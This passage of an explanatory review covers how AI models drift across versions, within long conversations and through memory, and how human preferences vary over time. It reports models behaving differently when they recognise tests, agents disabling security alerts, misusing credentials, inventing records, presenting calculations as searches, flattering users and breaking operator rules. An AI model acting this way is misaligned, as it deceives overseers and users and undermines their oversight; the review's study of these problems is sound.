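The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal. If people reward flattery, both the trial and the reward signal will favour a flattering model. The update may well have brought GPT-4o closer to what users approved of in the moment but further from the Model Spec, which discourages flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the point about the Spec to Fortune (2025). In an earlier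 statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for flattery, to let personality problems block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates. The episode lasted less than a week. A slower change, or one less obvious to users, could have lasted much longer.

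### Political and moral answers across versions

Several more recent studies compare how successive versions of a model answer the same political questions. Many of these studies use "drift" for any difference, including sudden changes that come with a new release.

Studies of ChatGPT tend to find that it started out left-leaning and has moved to the right. *"Turning right"?* ran the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale, over 3,000 times. All the versions were left-wing and libertarian, but the newer ones were significantly further right. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and also found the newer models less left-leaning. *Changing Tunes* asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 questions on 12 political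 topics every week for 36 weeks, and found a small shift to the right that often coincided with new releases.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the models adopted right-wing views. *Changing Tunes* also reports more hedging over time, and a left-leaning model that starts to give noncommittal answers will score further to the right. Brookings, a US research institute, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had changed notably in response to politics in Washington.

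A new version often differs in size as well as in training, which further complicates comparison. *Large Means Left* (2025) tested models on statements from a German voting-advice tool and found that larger models leaned further left. The release date and the language of the statements also mattered. If the effect of size holds for ChatGPT, growth in size can't explain a shift to the right, though it could hide part of one.

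Successive versions also don't always change in the same direction. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tests whether models give equal help with matched requests from opposite political sides. GPT-4o scored 52%, GPT-5 87%, GPT-5.2 51% and GPT-5.5 76%. Someone who compared only GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 would have missed the rise and fall between them. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) finds a similar pattern in social stereotypes across five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, with bias often falling and then returning in later versions.

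For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. To separate changes in a model from changes in the news, they included some questions whose answers could reasonably change during the campaign and others whose answers could not. If a model's answers to the second kind change, the likely cause is a change in the system. The researchers found both gradual and abrupt changes, and could match only some of them to announced updates.

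A company can replace the system behind a chatbot without changing the product's name. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations to score government policies twice a day for 30 days. Halfway through, Mistral moved his account to a new system, and the main sign of this on the screen was a renamed option. From that day, the chatbot's comments were three to four times longer, and its stated confidence was about one point lower on a five-point scale.

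Comparing versions is also harder once a company withdraws the older one. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 differed in which users they answered and in what they told them. Nobody outside xAI can query Grok 3 any more, so researchers have only its archived answers from February.

Most of this work measures models' positions but not what people want, so it can't show whether the alignment gap has changed. One exception is *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025), which gave many models a questionnaire about which moral concerns matter most and found that the more capable models differed more from a representative sample of people. But it compared all the models with one human survey, so it can't show whether people's moral views had changed.

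### When the developer's rules change too

Developers also change what they want from a model, as OpenAI may have done when it rewrote parts of its Model Spec in 2025. Anthropic calls its equivalent document for Claude a constitution.

Google provides a clearer case of a changed rule, although the rule is a company practice and not a published specification. For the 2024 elections in the United States and India, Google restricted what its Gemini chatbot would say about them. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a Washington Post analysis that found Gemini more recently taking a "both sides" approach to political questions. Refusing to discuss an election was correct under the earlier rule but may be a failure under the newer one, where the company wants a balanced summary.

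A tester who marked both versions by only one set of rules would fail some answers that were correct under the other set. The four-way comparison described earlier avoids this, if someone has kept dated copies of both sets.

### How OpenAI compares versions

OpenAI reported in late 2026 that it uses fixed tests, monitoring of real use, replayed conversations, and AI agents that search for failures.

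When OpenAI finds a way that a model fails, it often writes a fixed set of tasks with grading criteria and runs them on later versions. If the grading also stays the same, a change in the score suggests that the model has changed. These tests are good at showing whether an old problem has returned, but they cannot reveal a problem that nobody has written a test for, which is how OpenAI came to release the flattering model in 2025.

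Monitoring can catch unexpected failures. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent thought this included monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. But users and tasks change along with the model, so a higher failure rate may only mean that people are attempting harder tasks. OpenAI also has AI models search past conversations for drops in the user's mood, then look for something ChatGPT did wrong. This method would probably detect a model that irritates users sooner than one that flatters them.

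Replay, described in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), keeps the conversations the same and changes only the model. OpenAI takes conversations that people had with the old version, removes identifying details and replaces the old version's reply with one from the new version. It then counts how often the new replies contain each kind of undesired behaviour, and checks these estimates against real use after release.

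OpenAI tested its replay method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of behaviour. Across all the versions studied, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or about 7, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The method can easily miss a real change smaller than its error, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. But the replays contained a failure that nobody had been looking for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI worked this out in hindsight and says the method would have caught the problem before release.

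Replaying the same conversations every year lets developers compare many versions, but those conversations become less like what people currently ask. Recent conversations give more accurate estimates, but the conditions then differ from one comparison to the next, which makes long-term change harder to measure. Replay also covers only one reply at a time, so it can't show how a conversation with the new version would have continued. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection, but with 100,000 of its conversations the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

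OpenAI's auditor agents search for failures by changing the task depending on how the model responds. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records for lost data. The search differs for each version, so finding more failures in a new version might only mean that the auditor has improved. OpenAI deals with this by turning the auditors' findings into fixed tests, which it can use to compare models.

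### Models that recognise tests

All comparisons of test scores assume that being tested affects the old and new versions in the same way. This assumption fails if one version is better at detecting tests and behaves differently when it detects one.

The measured failure rate is s = r·t + (1 − r)·u, where r is the share of tests that the model recognises, t is its failure rate on those tests, and u is its failure rate when it detects no test. Suppose two versions both fail 2% of the time when they recognise a test and 10% of the time when they don't, but the old version recognises 20% of the tests and the new one 80%. The measured failure rate then falls from 8.4% to 3.6%, though the new version is no safer in real use.

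Models can behave worse when they recognise a test. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about being overseen respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. If the failure rate on recognised tests is 14% instead of 2%, the same formula gives 10.8% for the old version and 13.2% for the new one, so an unchanged model appears to have got worse. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that every score is too good. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, which suggests that test scores can still be used to rank models even when the rates are wrong.

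Replay makes tests harder for models to recognize. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify which conversations were tests, it flagged nearly all of the traditional tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. These figures may not hold for later models. OpenAI later warned that models can notice inconsistencies in simulated tools, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may be obviously artificial to the next.

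Kaplan points out that many other errors cancel out in a comparison between versions. If an AI judge is too lenient with both, for instance, the difference between their scores can still be right. The effect of test recognition cancels out only if both versions recognise the same tests and react in the same way, and newer models are generally better at recognising tests. Testers can at least measure how often each version recognises a test and report this beside the scores. Kaplan also found that his most obviously test-like questions did not give different results from the rest, though he says this doesn't rule out an effect.

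## Changes after release without a new version

A model's behaviour can change a good deal without any update from its developer. This can happen over the course of a fifty-reply conversation, which OpenAI's one-reply replays can't cover. It can also happen over months, as an assistant's memory fills with notes about its user or because the system keeps learning while people use it. Long conversations and stored notes don't change the weights, but continued learning may. An agent may also rewrite its own tools and procedures.

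### How a conversation feeds back into itself

A model processes its whole context window again for every reply, so its earlier answers become part of the input for later ones. If the developer's instructions are 500 words long, they make up half of the text after 500 words of conversation, but only 1% after 49,500. The instructions haven't changed, but the text added since may lead the model away from them.

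*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes how this could go wrong. An assistant responds both to the literal message and to the needs it infers from everything the user has said before. Its replies stay in the context, and later inferences build on them. Yao argues that the replies gradually come to depend less on the latest message and more on the history, while the user may find the assistant increasingly helpful and understanding. In an imagined example, an office worker keeps saying they are too tired to write a report. The assistant has inferred from earlier messages that they fear for their job, so it treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to finish.

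Yao's account is a conceptual proposal without measurements, but it makes a testable prediction. If researchers keep the latest message the same and lengthen the history, the reply should depend more and more on the history.

### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in models' answers and also in their activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer while it processes text. This was possible because the three models they studied, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, have public weights.

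The researchers first had each model answer the same 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They averaged the model's activations over each character's answers, which gave one long list of numbers per character. They made another list from the model's answers as its normal self, then subtracted the average of the character lists from it. The difference is a direction in activation space, which they call the assistant axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how closely the model resembles the ordinary helpful assistant that post-training produced.

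To check that the axis affects behaviour, they pushed the activations away from the assistant end and found that the models took on other identities more readily. When instructed to act as an economist, Qwen normally still said it was a language model from Alibaba, but after the push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

They then measured how the models' positions changed during conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects, with another AI model playing the user. Requests for help with coding and writing kept the models near the assistant end. The models moved much further away when the simulated user talked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them about AI and self-awareness. This happened in all three models and with three different models playing the user.

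However, the models don't seem to drift on their own. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. This counts against Yao's idea that the latest message loses its influence, at least over 15 turns and on this one measure. Earlier turns could still matter indirectly, because what a user writes depends on what the model wrote before.

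Distance from the assistant end is a warning sign but not harmful in itself. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from it, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across many characters, Lu and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between a model's position after one reply and its rate of harmful answers to the next question. In one conversation, Qwen told a simulated user with growing delusions that they were "touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama encouraged a simulated user who wanted to leave the world behind.

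The researchers also tried to stop the movement, with a method they call activation capping. It applies this rule at several layers:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the assistant axis with its length set to 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10, the rule adds 3 units in the assistant direction when the position is 7 and changes nothing when it is 12. In Qwen and Llama, the rule cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that gave the models a dangerous persona in order to misuse them, without lowering their overall scores on ability tests.

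Those prompts are deliberate attacks, usually made in a single message, so the 60% doesn't measure how well capping prevents gradual drift. The evidence on drift is a handful of conversations that the researchers replayed with capping on. The models gave safer answers, but the researchers kept the user's messages the same, and a real person would have responded differently to the new replies. All of this work was done in the laboratory, mostly with simulated users, on models much weaker than the strongest of the time.

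### Goal drift in long tasks

Drift is easier to score when an agent has one definite goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent then received news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal, though none of them ordered it to switch. The drift score is the fall in the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, compared with a run without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gives a score of 0.2.

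Each run lasted 30 steps, each representing a quarter of trading. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Almost all of this drift disappeared when the prompt also included an instruction to pursue only that goal and ignore the other, so much of it may have been a response to loose instructions. A human manager told only to make money might also listen when the fund's clients objected to its emissions.

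In a harder test, the agents had to maximise profit for up to 64 steps as a means to an end, notice when the fund had reached a certain size, and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the first phase had filled over 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). In the most difficult conditions, however, it failed to sell some of its old stocks. The agents generally drifted more by keeping old investments than by making bad new ones.

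Text length does not seem to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, the agents drifted much less in nearly every case. When they replaced the agents' past replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of these strings. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, so an agent that has bought oil shares for 32 steps tends to keep buying them. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

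Newer models drift much less under simple pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-step test with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the models tested except the older GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift.

The researchers then had each model take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted over 30 steps of managing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Qwen3-235B mostly continued in the wrong direction. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before they act usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer test in which the goal changed. The other models in that longer test put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. Switching to a better model in the middle of a task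 may therefore leave some of the old model's drift in place, because the new model reads the old one's record. The size of the effect depends heavily on the task, according to preliminary tests in a simulated emergency department.

A short test of obedience poorly predicted which models would drift during long tasks. Menon and colleagues gave the models one goal in the system prompt and a contradictory one in a user's message. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more reliably than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it was often more prone to drift in the long runs.

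Coding agents have shown faster drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models a rule to follow across 12 consecutive programming requests and placed arguments against it in the code comments. One rule was to prioritise speed over repeated security checks. GPT-5 mini broke this rule in none of ten runs at the start, but in all ten by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke it, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one run.

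GPT-5 mini and Haiku drifted mostly towards security and privacy. When the rule favoured security, comments that argued for speed or convenience had little effect on them. Both agents moved away from their operator's rule towards values that their developers had probably encouraged in training, so whether they became less aligned depends on whether alignment is judged against the operator's rule or the developers' values. Grok Code Fast 1's drift was more worrying, because comments persuaded it to export personal records without anonymising them.

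Saebo and colleagues found that violations tended to increase with the number of requests, but the agent had also read more hostile comments by then. The increase may therefore come from the accumulated arguments in those comments rather than from the length of the task. Some violations occurred without any comments, but many of these looked like mistakes.

These are laboratory tests with invented pressures, and they are short compared with real work. Arike and colleagues noted in 2025 that agents were already producing millions of tokens on some tasks. Results from 100,000 tokens may not hold at that length, and the effects could be larger or smaller.

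The most dramatic figures on long-running agents come from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which simulated 847 workflows using assumptions about how GPT-4 and two Claude models behave. In the simulation, groups of cooperating agents succeeded at 87.3% of tasks when stable and 50.6% when they had drifted, and drift set in after a median of 73 interactions. The "3 to 18 months" that the workflows cover are also simulated time.

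The comparison is also partly circular. Rath sorts systems into stable and drifted ones using an index that includes how often people have to intervene, then reports that drifted systems need more intervention. These figures are not reliable estimates of how often real agents fail.

### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that a model's drift from its goal settles at a limited level during a long conversation instead of growing indefinitely. At each turn, they compared the probabilities that a test model assigned to the next token with those that GPT-4.1 assigned, given the same conversation and the original goal. Their measure, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the more they differ.

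They then modelled the change in D from one turn to the next as ΔD = a + bD, where D is the current value. If b is negative, D tends towards the level −a/b. For example, with a = 4 and b = −0.2, that level is 20. From a value of 10, D rises by 2 on average, and from a value of 30 it falls by 2. For Llama 3.1 8B, Dongre and colleagues estimated a level of 20.4, which dropped to 17.6 when they reminded the model of its goal twice during the conversation. In some cases the divergence began to grow again after a reminder.

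The result is encouraging for short conversations, but it is weak evidence about long ones, because the tests lasted only about ten turns. A negative b can also come from noise, since an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one even if nothing pulls the model back. In the more realistic of the two tests, the drifting models were playing customers, not assistants. And because GPT-4.1 read the same conversation as the test model, a change that affected both alike would not show up in D. Even if drift does level off, it could do so at a point where the assistant still performs poorly, such as consistently ignoring a tenth of its instructions.

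### Stored memory

Closing a conversation clears the context window but not the assistant's memory. Memory systems typically store short statements, such as "the user is vegetarian", and place some or all of them ahead of the user's question in a later conversation. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main commercial assistants seem to insert a fixed list of these statements at the start of each conversation.

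Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) ran the most realistic experiment on how this affects answers, reported in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American college students brought their everyday questions to a chatbot the researchers had set up, asking 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the poster had done anything wrong. The models answered without any history, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history.

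| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with the whole history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

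In three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. Greater knowledge of the user can't explain this, because the profile contains less information. Jain and colleagues suspect the cause was the instruction that came with the profile, which told the model to personalise its answers. Some of the effect may not depend on the user at all. Llama's sycophancy rose by 15 points and Gemini's by 9 when the history consisted of unrelated synthetic conversations.

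The students' conversations were real, but the requests for advice were not their own, and all the conversations had been with GPT 4.1 Mini. The experiment therefore falls between a laboratory test and a study of real use.

The way a memory system shortens conversations can also make a model more likely to adopt a user's mistaken view. For *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed such a view, processed them with three commercial memory systems, and asked the models a related question. They counted how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without history. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases when it had the full conversation. With stored memories, the rate was 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2%, depending on the memory system. On science questions, the rate rose only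 from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

Suppose a user says that it is fine to read a partner's messages, and the assistant objects. The conversation contains both views, but a memory system may store only the user's view. The experiments fit this explanation. With the memory system Mem0, the rate was 43.7% when the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user's mistake and 42.1% when it had criticised the mistake, so Mem0 apparently stored little of the criticism. The rate dropped to 6.9% when the user went on to admit the mistake.

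Stored opinions can also improve answers. When the user had been right about a moral question and the model wrong, memory led the model to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of cases. A model with memory therefore follows its user more closely, and whether this helps depends on the user's judgment. Bensal and colleagues reduced the harmful effect by also storing the assistant's side of the conversation, or by storing a summary of the whole exchange.

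Pulipaka and colleagues report much higher failure rates. The median of the 18 models they tested failed on 97% of items about sycophancy and on 53% of items about leakage between topics, where a memory from one area of life wrongly affects an answer about another. But they had used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept those that also caused failures in models outside the search. The rates therefore show that nearly all the models have such failures, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Research on leakage is still sparse, and *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) counts only two benchmarks that test for it directly.

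These experiments measure agreement with the user and the use of irrelevant facts. They are evidence about whether memory makes a model less likely to follow its developer's instructions only where those instructions forbid flattery or favour neutral answers. They also compare answers with and without memory but don't follow one person's memory as it fills up, so they don't show whether the effect grows slowly over months, as drift would, or appears as soon as the assistant has stored its first few notes.

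### Continued learning

Some systems learn from their own use. A company may regularly fine-tune a model on recent conversations. An agent may train on records of tasks it completed, save advice for itself, or write new tools. Strictly speaking, a model with new weights is a new version, but it may be one that nobody has tested, announced or even named.

This kind of learning can accidentally make an agent less cautious. Suppose an agent receives 100 requests, 10 of which it should refuse. It refuses nine of these and wrongly carries out the tenth, so it completes 91 tasks. If it then trains on the tasks it completed, the training data contain no refusals and include one harmful task as an example of success. The developer may see only that the agent now completes more tasks.

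*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studied such risks in agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or the way they organise their work. It found problems with all four, even in agents built on leading models. Some agents became less safe after accumulating memories of past tasks, although their weights stayed fixed. Others created or reused tools with security flaws. The memories recorded the agents' own work, so a memory can weaken safety even if it contains nothing about a user's opinions.

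Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken its safety training, so a company that keeps training an assistant on its own customer records might weaken the assistant's safety training by accident. But in most fine-tuning experiments, researchers train a model once and then test it. A single round can't show whether small losses are more likely to add up over many rounds or to be repaired by later data.

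If a user wants things that the developer's specification forbids, continued learning could also lead the assistant to follow the user's wishes more closely and the specification less closely.

The evidence on continued learning comes from laboratory tests. As far as developers have disclosed, most widely used assistants keep their weights fixed between releases, so memory is the more immediate concern for ordinary users. That could change as companies give agents longer tasks and more freedom to improve their own methods.

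### Starting again

There is a good case that drift with fixed weights is a minor problem. Because the weights don't change, a user can get the original behaviour back by opening a new conversation. Often the user doesn't need to. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Qwen accepted the role of an insider-trading informant, but a series of practical questions brought it back towards its normal behaviour, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. Reminders reduced drift in Dongre and colleagues' experiments, and the newer models in Menon and colleagues' study hardly drifted under simple pressure. This argument probably holds for someone who asks an assistant a few questions about cooking and then closes the window.

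It works less well for long conversations. A new session can't undo advice that a person in distress has already followed, and the user has to notice that something is wrong before opening one. If Yao is right that an assistant can seem more understanding as it drifts, many users won't notice. Even if long conversations are rare, they may also account for a large share of the replies people read. Suppose that 95 out of 100 conversations contain 4 replies each and the other 5 contain 100 replies each. A test that stops after 15 replies covers 95% of the conversations completely, but misses 425 of the 880 replies, or 48%.

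Clearing an agent's context often leaves other changes in place. A fund managed by an agent still holds the wrong stocks, and a program still contains the code that an agent wrote while breaking its rules. A new agent that reads this work may continue the pattern, as several models did when they took over from GPT-4o mini. An agent that starts with no record loses the useful information along with the harmful. A summary is a common compromise, but it can leave out corrections, as memory systems do.

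Stored memory carries over into every new session unless the user switches it off or deletes it, and deleting only the notes that cause a problem requires knowing which ones they are. Changes to the weights remain even after the memory is gone. A developer can reverse them by restoring an earlier copy of the weights, if one exists, but this also discards anything useful the system has learned since.

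Testers can use these differences to find out where a change comes from. They can ask the same question in the long conversation, in a new conversation with memory, and in a new conversation without it, repeating each test several times because answers vary by chance. If the problem appears only in the long conversation, the text of that conversation is the likely cause. If it appears in a new conversation only with memory, the stored notes are the cause. If it appears in all three and was absent at release, something else must have changed, such as the weights, the system prompt or the tools.

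## How stable people's preferences and values are

People are harder to retest than AI assistants. Testers can restart an assistant and ask it the same question a hundred times, but people remember their earlier answers, get tired, and sometimes form an opinion only because somebody asked for one. When a person gives a new answer, the preferences that an AI system is meant to align with may have changed, or the measurement may have been poor.

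### Four reasons for a different answer

Suppose an assistant offers a user two pieces of advice about money, one blunt and one gentle. In March she prefers the blunt one, and in June she prefers the gentle one. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **Random error.** She hardly read the answers, or pressed the wrong button.
- **A preference formed in the act of choosing.** She had no settled view, so she made one up from whatever caught her attention that day.
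- **A change of circumstances.** She lost her job in May and finds blunt advice hard to take. If she found work, she would go back to her old answer.
- **Value change.** She has come to care less about wealth and more about kindness.

All four are response instability, because her answer differs, but only the last is value change.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews sixty years of behavioural research on the first two explanations. In one well-known result, people choose option A over option B, then rate B higher. In another, from the political scientist Philip Converse in 1964, people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own answers at other times, which suggested that many of them had no opinion to report.

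The same problem affects the ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, 4 to mistakes such as misreading the task, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. They inferred these causes partly from the content of the exchanges, so the split is a plausible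 interpretation rather than a measurement.

Such inconsistencies may not average out over many raters. In PluriHarms, a second dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Part of this difference could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether doing so would produce a better model.

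### Kidney patients over five sessions

Most rating data contain too few repeated questions to study change over time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues designed the study in *Moral Change or Noise?* around such repeats. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient's description covered eight features, including their number of dependents, the years of life they stood to gain, how long they had waited, how much they drank, and any violent crimes.

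The researchers recruited 1,410 people and invited them to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Each session contained 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise them. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

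Of the recruits, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The results cover the 404 of them who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The other two thirds dropped out or missed sessions, so those who remained may well have been more careful than average.

For each repeated comparison, the researchers noted which patient a person chose more often and counted how often the person chose the other. The average rate was between 6% and 20%, and it was higher for comparisons with more trade-offs. The chance that two of a person's answers to the same comparison differ is higher than this rate. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time gives different answers in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs.

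The measure also ignores the order of the answers. A person who chose patient A five times and then patient B five times would get the same score as one who alternated between them, even though the first person seems to have changed their mind and the second seems to be choosing at random.

To find out whether people were changing how they decided, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models for different sessions made the same predictions. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

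Two models of the same person can disagree even if the person has not changed, because 60 answers are too few to pin down how someone decides. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller kidney study, measured this effect by simulating participants who always followed one fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on only about 88% of comparisons, compared with about 80% for real participants. More than half of the disagreement would therefore have appeared even if the real participants had been perfectly consistent. Occasional slips, which the simulation left out, would have lowered the simulated participants' agreement further.

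### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues then split their 404 participants at the median in two ways, by how stable their answers were and by how stable their fitted models were.

| Answers | Fitted model | People | How their decisions developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | Did the same, but started from a more complicated way of deciding |
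| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way |
| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 | Weighed many features, whose importance varied between sessions |

The group sizes don't show how common instability is, because a split at the median always labels about half the people unsteady. Keswani and colleagues also report that, among the 153 people with unsteady answers and shifting models, the shift in priorities rose strongly over the sessions (a correlation of 0.74). This is weaker evidence that their priorities changed than it looks, because the measure is a running total of squared changes from one session to the next, which would grow even if the changes were pure noise.

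People were less consistent when their own apparent standards gave the two patients similar priority, and when they weighed more features, so carelessness alone does not explain the unsteady answers. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, as one would expect if they faced a close call. In one difficult comparison, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. But in the later study, the 153 least stable people decided faster than the 55 whose answers were unsteady but whose models were stable, so haste may have played some part.

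People whose answers are less stable are harder for an AI model to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. With GPT-2, an older language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 percentage points. Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, a model that always predicts that choice will be wrong 20% of the time.

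A rising error rate is better evidence of change, because constant noise would produce a constant error rate. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on answers from one session and tested it on later ones. For the least stable group, the error rate rose significantly after training on the first, third or fourth session, and the rise fell just short of significance after the second. The rise was modest. If the paper's regression uses natural logarithms, it implies that a model trained on this group's first session would have an error rate of about 27% on the tenth question afterwards and 31% on the 240th. For the most stable group, the figures are about 15% and 17%. People who grew tired and answered more carelessly in later sessions could have produced the same pattern.

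The study covers days, not years. The participants were laypeople with no stake in the outcome, and the patients were hypothetical. Doctors making real allocations might therefore be more consistent, or inconsistent in other ways.

It is also hard to tell from people's choices why they made them. People who came to rely on one feature may have worked out what they cared about, or grown tired and looked for a shortcut. An assistant might reasonably follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but both lead to the same answers. Asking people to explain their choices helps only somewhat, because the participants with steady answers rated more features as important than their choices seemed to reflect.

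### Separating error from change

Researchers can estimate how much of the difference between sessions is error by repeating questions within a session. *Moral Change or Noise?* combines repeats within and between sessions into one figure, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose people give different answers to the same question 9.5% of the time within a session and 15% between sessions.

If each person has a preferred patient and picks the other one by mistake with probability e, two answers from the same session differ when exactly one of them is a mistake, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to 0.095 gives an error rate of 5%.

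Now let c be the share of preferences that changed between the two sessions. If a preference stayed the same, the answers differ with probability 0.095, as before. If it changed, they differ unless exactly one is a mistake, so the probability is 0.905. Therefore:

0.15 = (1 − c) × 0.095 + c × 0.905 = 0.095 + c(1 − 0.19)

This gives c = 0.055 / 0.81, or about 6.8%. Subtracting 9.5% from 15% gives 5.5%, which is slightly too low because mistakes also hide some real changes.

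For every 1,000 preferences, about 68 changed. Of the 150 that appear to have changed, only about 61 really did. The calculation therefore estimates how many preferences changed, but not whose. An assistant that updated its picture of a user whenever an answer changed would be wrong more often than right.

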